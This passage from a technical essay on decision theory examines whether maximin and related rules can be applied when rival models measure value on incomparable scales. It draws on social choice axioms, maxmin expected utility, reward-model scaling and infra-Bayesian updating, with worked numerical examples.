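Maskin also derives a new result by treating each state as a person and applying d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem. Under conditions that include a common ordinal scale and a mild form of pessimism, leximin is the only possible rule. The theorem applies because Maskin's decision-maker ranks consequences the same way in every state, so levels are already comparable across states.

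### When payoff ranges do not overlap

Puppe and Schlag object that maximin can depend entirely on the states with the lowest payoffs. Their objection comes from a closer look at Milnor's symmetry axiom. They compare an option that gives 0 in the first state and 20 in the second with an option that gives 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second option because its lowest payoff is 1, while the first option's is 0.

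Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the second. Puppe and Schlag describe another rule for such cases. It ignores the bad states whenever there are good ones and ranks options by their lowest payoff in the good states. This rule picks (0, 20), because 20 is higher than 10, yet it also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms.

Symmetry is the only one of these axioms that compares payoffs between states. If payoffs of 10 and 25 are possible in both states, one option could give (10, 25) and another (25, 10). Swapping the state labels turns each option into the other, so symmetry requires a tie. A rule that ignored the first state would rank (10, 25) higher, violating symmetry. But when the two states have no payoffs in common, no such pair exists, so symmetry can't rule out ignoring the bad state.

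Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is again the only possible rule if the states' payoff ranges overlap and the ranking satisfies one more axiom, *C-independence*. This axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when every option is mixed, in the same proportion, with a prospect that is equally good in every state. Mixing in enough of such a prospect moves all the payoffs into the overlap, where Milnor's proof applies.

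The states' reward ranges must share more than one value. If the first state can give a reward of only 0 or 1 and the second only 1 or 20, the axioms allow either ranking of (0, 20) and (1, 1).

Minimax regret seems to avoid this problem because it uses only payoff differences within each state. An option's regret in a state is its shortfall from the best payoff available there, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the original example, (0, 20) has regrets of 1 and 0, while (1, 10) has regrets of 0 and 10, so minimax regret picks (0, 20). If the 10 becomes 19.5, the second option's largest regret falls to 0.5, and the rule picks that option instead.

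But finding the largest regret means comparing a loss in one state with a loss in another. Puppe and Schlag show that when the ranges don't overlap, the axioms for minimax regret also allow a rule that ignores either the good states or the bad ones. Adding an offset to one model's values doesn't change regret, but rescaling them can, so minimax regret needs gains to be comparable across models.

In some problems the ranges overlap naturally. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm with a unit cost of 1 and one customer who will pay up to 4. The firm sets a whole-number price from 0 to 4 without knowing its rival's price. Each possible rival price is a state. All profits are in the same currency, and the ranges overlap because the range of possible profits in every state includes a small loss. Prices of 1 to 4 tie under maximin, while a price of 3 minimizes maximum regret.

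When each model has its own reward function, there may be no definite answer to whether their ranges overlap. In the running example, V1 runs from 3 to 10 and V2 from 2 to 9, so they overlap. Adding 9 to V2 moves its range to 11 to 18, so they no longer overlap. Puppe and Schlag can state their condition because they assume one preference relation over the outcomes of all states. Without a similar assumption covering every model, their theorem can't justify maximin.

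### Do the axioms suit models as well as persons?

The dictatorship theorem covers rules that have to work for every possible table of values, a condition social choice theorists call an *unrestricted domain*. A decision-maker may have only one table. In the running example, someone could rank C first, A second and B third, and keep that ranking whatever the units. This breaks none of the axioms and follows neither model. But the ranking needs some basis, and a designer who wants to choose the rule before calculating the values can't write the ranking down in advance.

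Hedden and Nebel discuss a similar objection from the philosopher Susan Hurley. If a criterion of value and the options it applies to stay the same, its ranking of them can't change, so a rule doesn't need to cover cases where it does. In the same way, if a reward function is part of a model, changing the function produces a different model.

Hedden and Nebel reply that the decision-maker may not know the true values in advance. They also point out that the impossibility still holds with a single set of preferences, where only the units can change. This result requires the rule to depend only on the values, and the options to be varied enough that any three combinations of values occur among them. A short list of policies doesn't meet the second condition, so the theorem applies less directly to a single small problem than to a general method.

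Restricting the domain can also undermine the case for leximin. Maskin gives an example in which outcomes can only be bad, middling or good. One rule agrees with leximin except that it prefers one bad and two good outcomes to three middling ones, yet it satisfies all the conditions that would otherwise single out leximin.

Anonymity is harder to justify for hypotheses than for persons. Among persons, it expresses the idea that nobody should count for more because of who they are. Hypotheses have no claim to fair treatment, and some may be much more probable than others. If the decision-maker has probabilities and gains that are comparable across models, a weighted sum can use both, while anonymity forces equal weights. When choosing a policy, Cohen and Hutter's agent uses probabilities only to decide which models to include.

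The symmetry axiom for states of nature has a better justification, since it describes a decision-maker who has no reason to think one state more probable than another. But equal weights still depend on how someone divided the possibilities into models, because including the same hypothesis as two models doubles its weight. Duplicates don't affect maximin, but adding a single pessimistic model can determine its choice.

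Dictatorship may also be easier to defend for models than for persons. Hedden and Nebel mention a view about moral uncertainty called My Favorite Theory, on which a person follows the moral theory they have most confidence in and turns to others only when that theory ranks the options equally. Someone could do the same with models without a common unit. But a model with a probability of 51% would then override one with 49%, even if it favored its option only slightly. If the first model were split into two equally probable versions, the 49% model would decide instead.

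Some models may be comparable with each other but not with the rest. For example, two models might measure value in dollars while a third only ranks the policies. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that covers such groups. According to the theorem, if a rule is continuous and satisfies the usual independence and Pareto conditions over an unrestricted domain, one group must determine the whole ranking. In the example, the rule must rank the policies using either the two dollar models alone or the third model alone.

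Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the invariance requirement, which they think is based on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation. Doubling every V2 value could mean that the same stakes are now expressed in smaller units, or that the stakes under model 2 are really twice as high. Under this requirement, the ranking must be the same in both cases, even though only the first is just a change of notation. Without the requirement, many non-dictatorial rules become possible. But a decision-maker who has only the numbers still can't tell which of the two happened.

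The invariance axioms also take as given which values are comparable. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to fill this gap for people's utilities, which they treat as comparable if the same change to the options, such as adding t units of some good, raises everyone's utility by t. They prove that if a planner uses these comparisons and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, the planner must rank options by a sum of utilities.

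## When do models share units to begin with?

Models share units when they use the same utility function, even if they assign different probabilities to outcomes. Their expected values are then on a common scale, which the maximin rule requires. The best-known theory of this kind is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989.

### One utility function for every prior

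In this theory, an *act* gives a lottery over outcomes in each state of nature. The decision-maker has a utility function u and a set of *priors*, which are probability distributions over the states. An act's value is its lowest expected utility across the priors. Each prior therefore serves as a model, but all the priors use the same u.

Suppose a bet gives an outcome with utility 10 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, and the priors put the probability of rain anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The bet's expected utility ranges from 4.4 to 6.8, so a decision-maker who goes by the worst case values it at 4.4. A *constant act* gives the same outcome whatever the weather. If that outcome has utility 5, the act's expected utility is 5 under every prior, so the decision-maker prefers it to the bet. Constant acts link the priors' utility scales because each one has the same expected utility under every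 prior.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive u from preferences between acts instead of assuming it. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy three further axioms:

- *Certainty-independence*, which appeared earlier as C-independence: mixing the same amount of a constant act into every act leaves the ranking unchanged.
- *Monotonicity*: if one act gives a lottery at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good overall.
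- *Uncertainty aversion*, the counterpart of Milnor's convexity axiom: mixing two equally good acts never makes things worse.

For constant acts, certainty-independence implies the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a utility function that is unique up to one scale factor and one offset. By monotonicity, two acts that give equally good lotteries in every state are equally good overall, so the value of any act depends only on this utility in each state. Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion then imply that the value is the minimum expected utility over a set of priors.

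To apply monotonicity, we compare what two acts give in one state by asking which result would be better if the person received it in every state. The axiom fails for someone who prefers sunglasses on dry days but would choose an umbrella if they had to carry the same thing in all weather. Mononen describes monotonicity as the main axiom that rules out utilities that vary with the state in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* (2025). Models with separate reward functions have no equivalent of a constant act, which gives the same result in every state, unless someone can identify a result that is worth the same under each model.

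### What choices reveal when utility depends on the state

As the comparison with averaging showed, we can't infer a state's probability separately from its utility scale by observing an expected utility maximiser's choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) illustrates this with a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard basis for subjective expected utility. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer wants to infer from his bets how likely he thinks each outcome is.

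Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but each dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will bet as if the operation had a 2/3 chance of success. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so an observer who infers 2/3 from his bets will see no sign of a mistake. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the observer would conclude that he thinks the operation cannot fail.

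Choices can reveal some kinds of state dependence. Suppose that an operation has a 50% chance of failing, and that x dollars have a utility of x if it succeeds and √x if it fails. Mr Smith can bet on failure, or on an event with a 10% probability that can happen only if the operation succeeds. For a prize of $100 he prefers the 10% event, because its expected utility is 10 rather than 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on failure, because its expected utility is 1.5 rather than 0.9. This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms. Choices can therefore reveal a difference in the shape of two utility functions, but not a difference in scale alone.

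In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) also use the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the person's actual preferences to be consistent with them. In the version Baccelli discusses, Mr Smith compares lotteries over pairs such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". The lotteries specify all the probabilities, so his own beliefs don't affect his answers, and the answers put the utilities for both states on one scale.

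We could ask the same questions about models by having a person compare one history under model 1 with another under model 2. If the answers satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single scale would cover both models. But Baccelli points out that many of these comparisons don't correspond to any real choice. People act on one set of beliefs at a time, so nobody can choose between a lottery they face while believing failure is likely and one they face while believing it is unlikely. The common scale would therefore rest on judgements that we can't confirm by observing behaviour.

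Mononen shows that we can learn more from people's choices when they follow the maximin rule. Suppose someone considers every probability of injury possible, and so values an insurance contract at the lower of their utilities when injured and when healthy. If they can buy as much cover as they like, and choose an amount that leaves them with $120 when injured and $90 when healthy, those two outcomes must have equal utility for them. Otherwise they could raise the lower utility by changing the amount of cover.

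More generally, choices under maxmin expected utility determine the utilities in all states up to one common scale factor and offset, provided the set of priors is *full-dimensional*. This condition implies some uncertainty about the relative probability of any two states. If all the priors agree on the probability of an event, choices no longer determine how utilities inside that event compare with those outside it. An observer can use Mononen's result to discover which comparisons a maximin chooser already makes, but a designer who hasn't made any comparisons yet can't get them from it.

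### Measured quantities and observed rewards

A designer can give models a common unit by defining reward as a quantity that all of them predict. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton do this in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, in a case study on preventing heart disease and stroke in people with type 2 diabetes. Two well-known sources, the Framingham Heart Study and a risk assessment from two American cardiology bodies (ACC/AHA), give conflicting estimates of a patient's risk, so the case study uses a separate model for each.

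The reward is the same in both models. Each year that a patient lives without a first stroke or heart disease event counts as 1, minus a deduction for the side effects of any medicines. The total is in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a standard measure in health policy. For every 1,000 women, three policies produce these gains over never starting treatment:

| Policy | Gain under ACC/AHA | Gain under Framingham |
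|---|---|---|
| Best under ACC/AHA | 205.2 | 1,401.1 |
| Best under Framingham | −155.3 | 1,670.4 |
| Compromise, from weighting the models equally | 147.9 | 1,464.1 |

Applied to total QALYs, the maximin rule picks the policy that is best under the Framingham model, because that model gives the policy a lower total than the ACC/AHA model does. Yet under ACC/AHA, this policy is worse than no treatment.

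If we apply the rule to the gains in the table, it picks the policy that is best under ACC/AHA. Both calculations use QALYs, but the total without treatment differs between the models, so subtracting it shifts each model's values by a different amount. A shared unit makes gains comparable, but comparing totals also requires a shared zero. The decision-maker has to choose whether the worst case means the fewest healthy years or the smallest benefit from treatment.

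Even if all the models measure profit in dollars, they share a unit of utility only if a dollar matters equally under each, and for Mr Smith it doesn't.

Models also share a scale when they predict a reward signal that the agent observes, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. If one model predicts a reward of 3 and another predicts 30, and the agent then receives 3, the second model loses credibility. Multiplying a model's rewards by ten would therefore change its predictions. The models can still disagree about rewards that the agent hasn't yet seen, but they are disagreeing about what number will appear. They share the signal's scale even if the signal is a poor measure of what the designer wanted.

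### Anchoring the scale with two outcomes

Suppose that two outcomes, x and y, occur in every model and mean the same in each, and that y is always better than x. A designer can then set u(x) = 0 and u(y) = 1 everywhere. The anchored value of policy π under model m is

(Vm(π) − um(x)) / (um(y) − um(x)).

Changing a model's original offset has no effect, because the offset cancels in both differences. Changing its scale factor has no effect either, because this multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number.

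Suppose the policies in the running example control a repair robot. Let x be a run in which the robot does nothing, and y a run in which it completes one standard repair and stops.

| | Original, model 1 | Original, model 2 | Anchored, model 1 | Anchored, model 2 | Lower anchored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | |
| y | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 10 | 0.67 |
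| C | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The rule now picks A instead of C. Multiplying all of model 2's original numbers by 100, including those for x and y, would not change the anchored values. Within a model, a value of 3 for A means that a one-third chance of A, with x otherwise, is exactly as good as y.

One objection is that the models may describe the world in different terms. Model 1 might include individual repairs, while model 2 includes only how many hours the machines run. Someone must then decide how many hours correspond to one repair. If they choose a run with a utility of 3 under model 2, instead of 0, the anchored values under that model fall to 0.75 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.75 for C, and the rule goes back to picking C.

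A deeper objection is that the difference between x and y may matter more under one model than another. Suppose a single repair makes almost no difference under model 2, so the gap between x and y is only 0.01. Anchoring rescales this gap to 1, which multiplies every other difference under model 2 by 100. The values under model 2 become 300, 1,000 and 700, and model 1 alone determines the choice. If the policies had been worse than x under model 2, rescaling would have made their values extremely negative, and model 2 would have determined the choice instead.

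Commenters on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining moral theories, discuss a similar proposal to give one dollar the same value in every theory. One concern is that this could give pathological answers for theories in which dollars barely matter. A commenter suggests using a small share of everything a person owns instead, since a theory is more likely to place value on at least some of it. Another objection is that the value of one more dollar reflects only small changes near the present situation, so nearly identical theories could get very different weights.

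### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does. The designer must assume a *behavioural model*, which specifies how rewards lead to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Watching the same person in several environments can rule some of them out. But if the designer assumes that people act optimally, no number of environments can reveal the scale of the rewards, because rescaling them all never changes which policy is best.

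The behavioural model may also be wrong. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, but much research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, describes people better. Two models with different discounting assumptions can infer different rewards from the same actions, and changing the units won't always make those rewards match.

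Learning the behavioural model and the rewards together doesn't remove the ambiguity. Someone who maximises a reward function R acts exactly like someone who minimises −R, so the actions alone don't show which outcomes are good. The same paper describes impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for this combined problem, which show that a learner biased towards joint simplicity always faces some degenerate solutions.

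### Scores from pairwise comparisons

Developers of language models often train reward models on people's choices between two responses. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts these choices into scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind it. Each response has a true score r, but an annotator perceives that score plus a personal error, and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

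1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))).

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the data cannot determine the offset. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own offset. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in limiting comparisons this way, and comparisons across prompts would link the offsets.

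The scale of a model's rewards depends on how much its annotators' errors vary. Suppose two groups agree that one response is better than another by 2 units, but the second group's errors are four times as large. The first group picks the better response about 88% of the time, and the second about 62%. If developers fit the standard formula to each group separately, they get score gaps of 2 and 0.5, even though both groups care equally about the difference.

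The assumed shape of the errors also matters. With normally distributed errors, the same choices give different gaps:

| How often annotators prefer the better response | Score gap, logistic errors | Score gap, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.18 |
| 98% | 4 | 2.10 |

The largest gap is four times the smallest under the logistic assumption and about 3.4 times under the normal one, so no scale factor can turn one column into the other. The relative sizes of gaps within a single reward model therefore depend partly on an assumption about noise.

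Sun and colleagues argue that choosing the best response doesn't require this precision, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. Their argument is reasonable for a single reward model, but not for taking the minimum over several, which requires comparable reward levels.

### Are comparisons between theories of value facts?

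Two moral theories can agree on everything that will happen and still value it differently. *Average utilitarianism* ranks worlds by the average welfare of their inhabitants, while *total utilitarianism* ranks them by the sum. Suppose someone can create a world with either one person whose welfare is 10 or a thousand people whose welfare is 1 each. The averages are 10 and 1, so average utilitarianism favors the first world. The totals are 10 and 1,000, so total utilitarianism favors the second.

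Someone who is 99% confident in average utilitarianism might weight these numbers by their confidence and add them up. This gives 10 for the single person and 10.99 for the thousand, so they would choose the thousand because of a theory they consider very unlikely. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* uses a similar example to argue for normalising the theories before adding them. The maximin rule, applied to the same numbers, gives 10 and 1, so it picks the single person.

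On one view, there are facts about how the scales of different theories compare, which people can discover or get wrong. The main support is that theories often have something in common. Average and total utilitarianism assign the same number to any world with one inhabitant, so it seems natural to match their scales there, which gives the figures above.

But under both theories, it is also an improvement to give one more unit of welfare to one person in a world of a thousand. This raises the total by 1 and the average by 0.001, so matching the theories on it multiplies all the averages by 1,000. The single person then has an average of 10,000 and a total of 10, while the thousand people have 1,000 for both, so the maximin rule now picks the thousand people. Both matches are examples of anchoring, and both use outcomes that the theories describe in the same terms.

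A defender of factual comparisons can reply that these are two versions of average utilitarianism, with the same rankings but different stakes. Hedden and Nebel's distinction between smaller units and higher stakes is compatible with this reply. The person would then have to divide their confidence between the versions, and it isn't obvious what evidence could favour one over the other.

Another view is that we stipulate comparisons by choosing a rule for putting theories on a common scale and defending it by its properties, such as treating the theories fairly. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* takes this approach and reports joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on several statistical normalisations. They found none that was clearly better in every respect. If two equally defensible conventions lead to different policies, which result counts as the worst case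 depends partly on the convention.

It is also possible that values can't be compared across theories. A theory may rank options, and perhaps lotteries, but nothing in two such rankings relates one to the other. On this view, the maximin rule can't be applied to rival theories, but My Favorite Theory can, because it follows one theory at a time.

People seem to make such comparisons easily, which is a difficulty for this view. Someone unsure whether animal suffering matters may think that wrongly ignoring it would be far worse than giving up meat for nothing. A sceptic can answer that this person is holding the value of human interests constant across the two theories, which is another case of anchoring. Anchoring is plausible when theories differ in only one respect, but it offers little help when they have almost nothing in common. For such cases, a commenter on the post suggests giving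 each theory control of a share of the resources for now and postponing most of the work of combining them until people understand better how to do it.

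## Can a scale factor inside the minimum carry information?

An accidental change of units can alter the maximin choice for no good reason. But some theories deliberately multiply the values under each hypothesis by its own number before taking the minimum. That number reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, or how confident the decision-maker is in the hypothesis.

One such theory is *infra-Bayesianism*, which extends Bayesian learning to agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Diffractor and Vanessa explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that this is normal for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent. The agent may still learn something useful, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0, while knowing nothing about the other bits. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability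 distributions with that property, and it judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

### Affine measures and new evidence

The elements of an infra-Bayesian set can be more general than probability distributions. An *affine measure* consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b, where λ and b are at least 0. If f gives the total return of every possible history, the value of f under the affine measure is

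λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

A policy's score is the lowest of these values over the set. If every λ is 1 and every b is 0, the rule is maxmin expected utility.

The scale factors and offsets come from how the agent learns. Suppose an alarm sounds that had a probability of 0.5 under model 1 and 0.01 under model 2. Model 1 should now count for more, because it gave the alarm fifty times the probability. But if the agent only conditions each distribution on the alarm, both distributions again add up to 1, and the agent loses track of which model predicted better.

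Scaling down the values of a model that predicted worse backfires under the minimum when returns are positive. If model 1's values are multiplied by 0.5 and those of model 2, the worse predictor, by 0.01, model 2's values end up close to 0, so it becomes more likely to supply the minimum. The same scaling would work for an agent that averages across models, because there the scale factors act like prior weights.

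For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can stop or continue after the alarm. Stopping has an expected return of 0.9 under model 1 and 0.4 under model 2, while continuing has 0.2 and 0.8. Without an alarm, the agent's expected return would have been 0.6 under either model.

| Method | Stop: model 1, model 2 | Continue: model 1, model 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition each model separately | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | Stop |
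| Scale by the probability of the alarm | 0.45, 0.004 | 0.1, 0.008 | Continue |
| Scale, then add the offset | 0.75, 0.598 | 0.4, 0.602 | Stop |

In the second row, model 2 alone determines the choice. The third row corrects this by adding the contribution to each model's expected return from the branch that didn't occur. Under model 1, "no alarm" had a probability of 0.5, so the offset is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Under model 2, the probability was 0.99, so the offset is 0.594. Model 2's values are now high because, under that model, most of the agent's expected return came from histories without an alarm.

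The agent would have calculated the same values as those in the third row when comparing the plans "stop if there is an alarm" and "continue if there is an alarm" beforehand. It therefore still wants to carry out the plan that looked best in advance, a property called *dynamic consistency*.

Offsets can matter even when all the models predicted the evidence equally well. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, the agent gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

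Suppose the coin lands heads. Saying "heads" earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and saying "tails" earns the reverse, so an agent that conditions each environment separately considers them equally good. But if the agent would have said "tails" on tails, the other branch contributed 0.5 to the expected value in the first environment and only 0.25 in the second. Including these contributions, saying "heads" has expected values of 1 and 0.25, while saying "tails" has expected values of 0.5 and 0.75. The agent should say "tails", because it earns reward in the environment where the other branch contributed less, which raises the worst expected value from 0.25 to 0.5.

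### Normalising a set without equalising its members

Bayesian conditioning ends by rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Infra-Bayesian updating ends by rescaling the whole set so that a return of 0 in every history has value 0 and a return of 1 in every history has value 1.

In the alarm example, the constant 0 has values of 0.3 and 0.594, so its score is 0.3. The constant 1 has values of 0.8 and 0.604, so its score is 0.604. The agent subtracts 0.3 from both offsets, then divides both scale factors and both offsets by the difference between the two scores, 0.304.

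| | Scale and offset before | Scale and offset after |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.64 and 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 and 0.594 | 0.033 and 0.967 |

Stopping now scores about 0.98 and continuing about 0.33, so their order is unchanged. The procedure fails only if the constants 0 and 1 have the same score. In that case, nothing the agent does can affect its worst case, and it has no more basis for choosing than a Bayesian who conditions on an event of probability 0.

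This normalisation is like converting a whole table from dollars to cents. It leaves model 1's scale factor fifty times model 2's and doesn't put separate reward functions into a common unit. If the agent instead normalised each affine measure separately, every λ would become 1 and every b would become 0, erasing what the agent had learned about the models' predictions. The two answers in the coin example would then tie again.

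### A bet that depends on the scale factor

A normalised set can still have unequal scales, and these can affect choices. Suppose someone has wealth of 1/2 and can bet any part of it, at even odds, on whether an outcome is 0 or 1. Their set contains two measures with no offsets. The first puts all its probability on outcome 0 and has a scale factor of 3, while the second puts all its probability on outcome 1 and has a scale factor of 1.

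If they bet x on outcome 1, they end up with 1/2 − x after outcome 0 and 1/2 + x after outcome 1. Their score is the lower of 3(1/2 − x) and 1/2 + x. As x grows, the first falls and the second rises, so the best bet is where the two are equal, at x = 1/4, which gives a score of 3/4. If both scale factors were 1, the score would be the lower of 1/2 − x and 1/2 + x, and it would be best not to bet.

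The bettor therefore bets on the outcome with the *smaller* scale factor. An averager with weights of 3 and 1 would instead put everything on outcome 0.

A scale factor can also be read as part of a guarantee. If a policy scores v and μ is the true distribution, the expected return is at least (v − b)/λ. The bettor's score of 3/4 guarantees a wealth of 3/4 if the outcome is 1, but only 1/4 if it is 0, where the scale factor is 3. With an ordinary set of distributions, the guaranteed minimum is the same for every member.

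One objection is that nothing in the world seems to determine this factor. Someone who chooses a set of distributions is claiming that the true distribution is in it, but a factor of 3 could be a number they picked to rationalise the bet they wanted to make.

However, evidence can supply such a factor. Suppose the evidence had probability 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, and the bettor would have had nothing if it hadn't appeared. The scale factors are then 0.6 and 0.2, with no offsets, and they normalise to 3 and 1. The bettor guards against the second hypothesis because it implied, before the evidence came in, an 80% chance of ending up with nothing.

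If they would have kept their wealth of 1/2 without the evidence, the offsets would be 0.2 and 0.4. Not betting would then be the best choice, even though the hypotheses predicted the evidence exactly as before. The scale factors therefore can't be interpreted without the offsets.

### A working agent with one return function

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working reinforcement learning agent based on these ideas. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as choosing between the arms of a slot machine.

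An infra-Bayesian set is usually infinite, but only its corner points can affect the minimum, so the agent stores a finite list of those points. It can combine hypotheses by averaging them with prior weights, as a Bayesian would, or by pooling them in one set and taking the minimum over all of them. At each step it scores a list of policies, acts on the best one, and updates the scale and offset of each stored measure.

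With a single measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed problems. In another test, the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second arm's from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, but Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesians who were certain of one corner of the allowed range.

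They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave $1 in an open one. The agent correctly left the $1 when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55.

In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the first arm was a trap in risky worlds, where it sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took the minimum over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. Regret here is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

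| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and much worse when most were safe. In both cases, all its hypotheses used the same return function, which also determined the offsets, so a loss of 1,000 meant the same thing in every world. The experiments test caution about which world is true, but they can't show what would happen if each hypothesis measured returns in its own units.

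### Confidence as a multiplier

Economists have also introduced deliberate scale factors. In maxmin expected utility, a prior is either in the set or out of it. Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, instead give each prior p a confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1, with full confidence in at least one prior. They ignore priors below some confidence threshold, and value an act at the lowest remaining figure for

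(expected utility under p) / φ(p).

Dividing by a small number makes a positive value larger, so a prior that inspires little confidence is less likely to supply the minimum.

Suppose V1 and V2 in the running example share a unit, and 0 is the utility of the worst possible outcome. If the decision-maker has full confidence in model 1 and a confidence of 0.25 in model 2, which is above the threshold, they multiply V2 by 4. The choice then moves from C to A, the best policy under the model they trust more, just as it did when the same multiplication was only a change of units.

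The multiplier's effect again depends on where zero is. If we first subtract 2 from every value in the original table, multiplying V2 by 4 gives scores of 0, 1 and 5, so we choose C instead of A. The theory therefore fixes the worst outcome at 0 and leaves only the unit of utility free.

Utilities also can't be negative here, because dividing a negative utility by a low confidence would give the least trusted prior the most influence. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Maxmin weighted expected utility*, show that when no utility is above 0, the decision-maker can multiply by the confidence instead. They also drop the threshold, since a low weight already reduces a prior's influence.

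Halpern and Leung's main criticism is that nothing in the axioms favours dividing by the confidence over dividing by its square. If the confidence in model 2 is 0.5, the first method multiplies V2 by 2, which makes C the choice, while the second multiplies it by 4, which makes A the choice. They conclude that confidence values have "no cardinal meaning", because only the final multiplier affects choices.

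Even when the formula is fixed, different confidence functions can produce the same choices. *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2011) describes how to find the highest confidence in a prior that is consistent with someone's preferences. For each act, we divide its expected utility under the prior by the utility of a guaranteed outcome that the person considers equally good. The highest consistent confidence is the lowest of these ratios.

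The bettor's best bet leaves 1/4 after outcome 0 and 3/4 after outcome 1, and they consider it as good as having 3/4 for certain. For outcome 0, the ratio of the amount left to the certain amount is therefore 1/3, which is the lowest any act gives and the reciprocal of the scale factor, 3.

The method can also assign confidence to priors that have no effect. Someone who maximises expected utility and is certain that a coin is fair gets a maximal confidence of 0.4 in the prior that heads has probability 0.8. But an act's expected utility under that prior, divided by 0.4, is never lower than its expected utility under the fair coin, so the prior makes no difference to their choices.

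### Weighting regret

Weights are simpler to apply to regret, the shortfall from the best available option, than to rewards. Regret is never negative, and the decision-maker wants its maximum to be low, so multiplying a hypothesis's regrets by a small number reduces that hypothesis's influence. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, use this to let a cautious decision-maker learn.

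In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. The fall breaks either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop to check.

| Option | Regret if 1 is broken | Regret if 10 are broken | Highest regret | Highest weighted regret after the news |
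|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

At first both hypotheses have a weight of 1, and the robot checks. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This report had a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. The robot divides both probabilities by the larger one, so the weights become 1 and about 0.39, and it now prefers to continue. If it had conditioned each hypothesis separately, it would still be certain of one broken cupcake under the first and ten under the second, so its regrets would be unchanged and it would still check.

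As more evidence arrives from a stable source, the weights of the hypotheses closest to the truth approach 1 and the others approach 0. The rule then approaches ordinary expected utility maximisation.

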